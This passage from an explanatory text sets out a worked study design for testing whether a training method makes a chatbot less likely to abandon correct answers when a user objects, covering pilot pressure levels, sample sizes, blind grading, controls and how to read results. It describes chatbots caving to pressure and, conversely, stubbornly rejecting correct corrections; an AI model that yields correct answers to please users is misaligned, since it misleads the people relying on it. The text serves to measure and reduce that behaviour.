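Together, the two studies suggest that a hard test is a reasonable way to find out whether an intervention can work. Estimating the size of its effect in ordinary use requires separate evidence.

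### A plan for one study

Suppose a developer has a new training method meant to make a chatbot less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In ordinary use, the current version abandons a correct answer this way in 0.05% of replies, so detecting a halving of that rate would take about 94,000 replies from each version.

1. **Choose the effect.** They decide that halving the odds of caving is the smallest effect of interest.

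2. **Pilot three levels of pressure.** The user objects once, three times or five times, with 200 conversations at each level. The investigators want a caving rate between 10% and 50%. Suppose the current version caves 1%, 8% and 25% of the time. They choose five objections.

3. **Set the sample size.** Halving the odds would reduce the caving rate from 25% to 14.3%, which takes about 210 conversations per version to detect. They use 400 new factual questions, with one conversation per question for each version. This gives about 97% power even if pairing doesn't help.

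4. **Add a positive control.** In the pilot, an instruction to stick to the facts reduced caving to 2%. The control is the current version with that instruction on a random half of the questions, so its expected caving rate is 13.5%.

5. **Grade the replies.** People who don't know which version wrote each reply decide whether it caved. They also rate how completely it gave in, as a secondary outcome.

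6. **Check for stubbornness.** A chatbot that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. The investigators therefore add 200 conversations per version in which the user's objection is correct. If the current version accepts 90% of these corrections, this is enough to test whether the new version's rate has fallen by less than ten points.

7. **Fix the validity checks.** A null result will count only if the current version's caving rate is again between 10% and 50% and the positive control does significantly better than the current version.

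8. **Test whether the effect carries over.** The investigators repeat the comparison with 400 unseen questions and a different kind of pressure, such as a user who claims to be an expert. They also generate 20,000 replies per version to the beginnings of ordinary conversations and have people check every reply that an AI grader flags. With about ten failures expected from the current version, this sample would usually reveal a tripling of the rate but miss a halving.

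| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The new version does better under both kinds of pressure | The training reduces caving under pressure. A benefit in ordinary use is plausible, but its size is unknown |
| It does better only with repeated objections | The benefit may be specific to that kind of pressure |
| The validity checks pass, and the 90% interval excludes a halving of the odds | The training doesn't have a worthwhile effect under repeated objections |
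| A validity check fails and there is no significant difference | The study is inconclusive |
| The new version rejects many more correct objections, or caves more often in ordinary conversations | The training has a harmful side effect, even if it helps under pressure |
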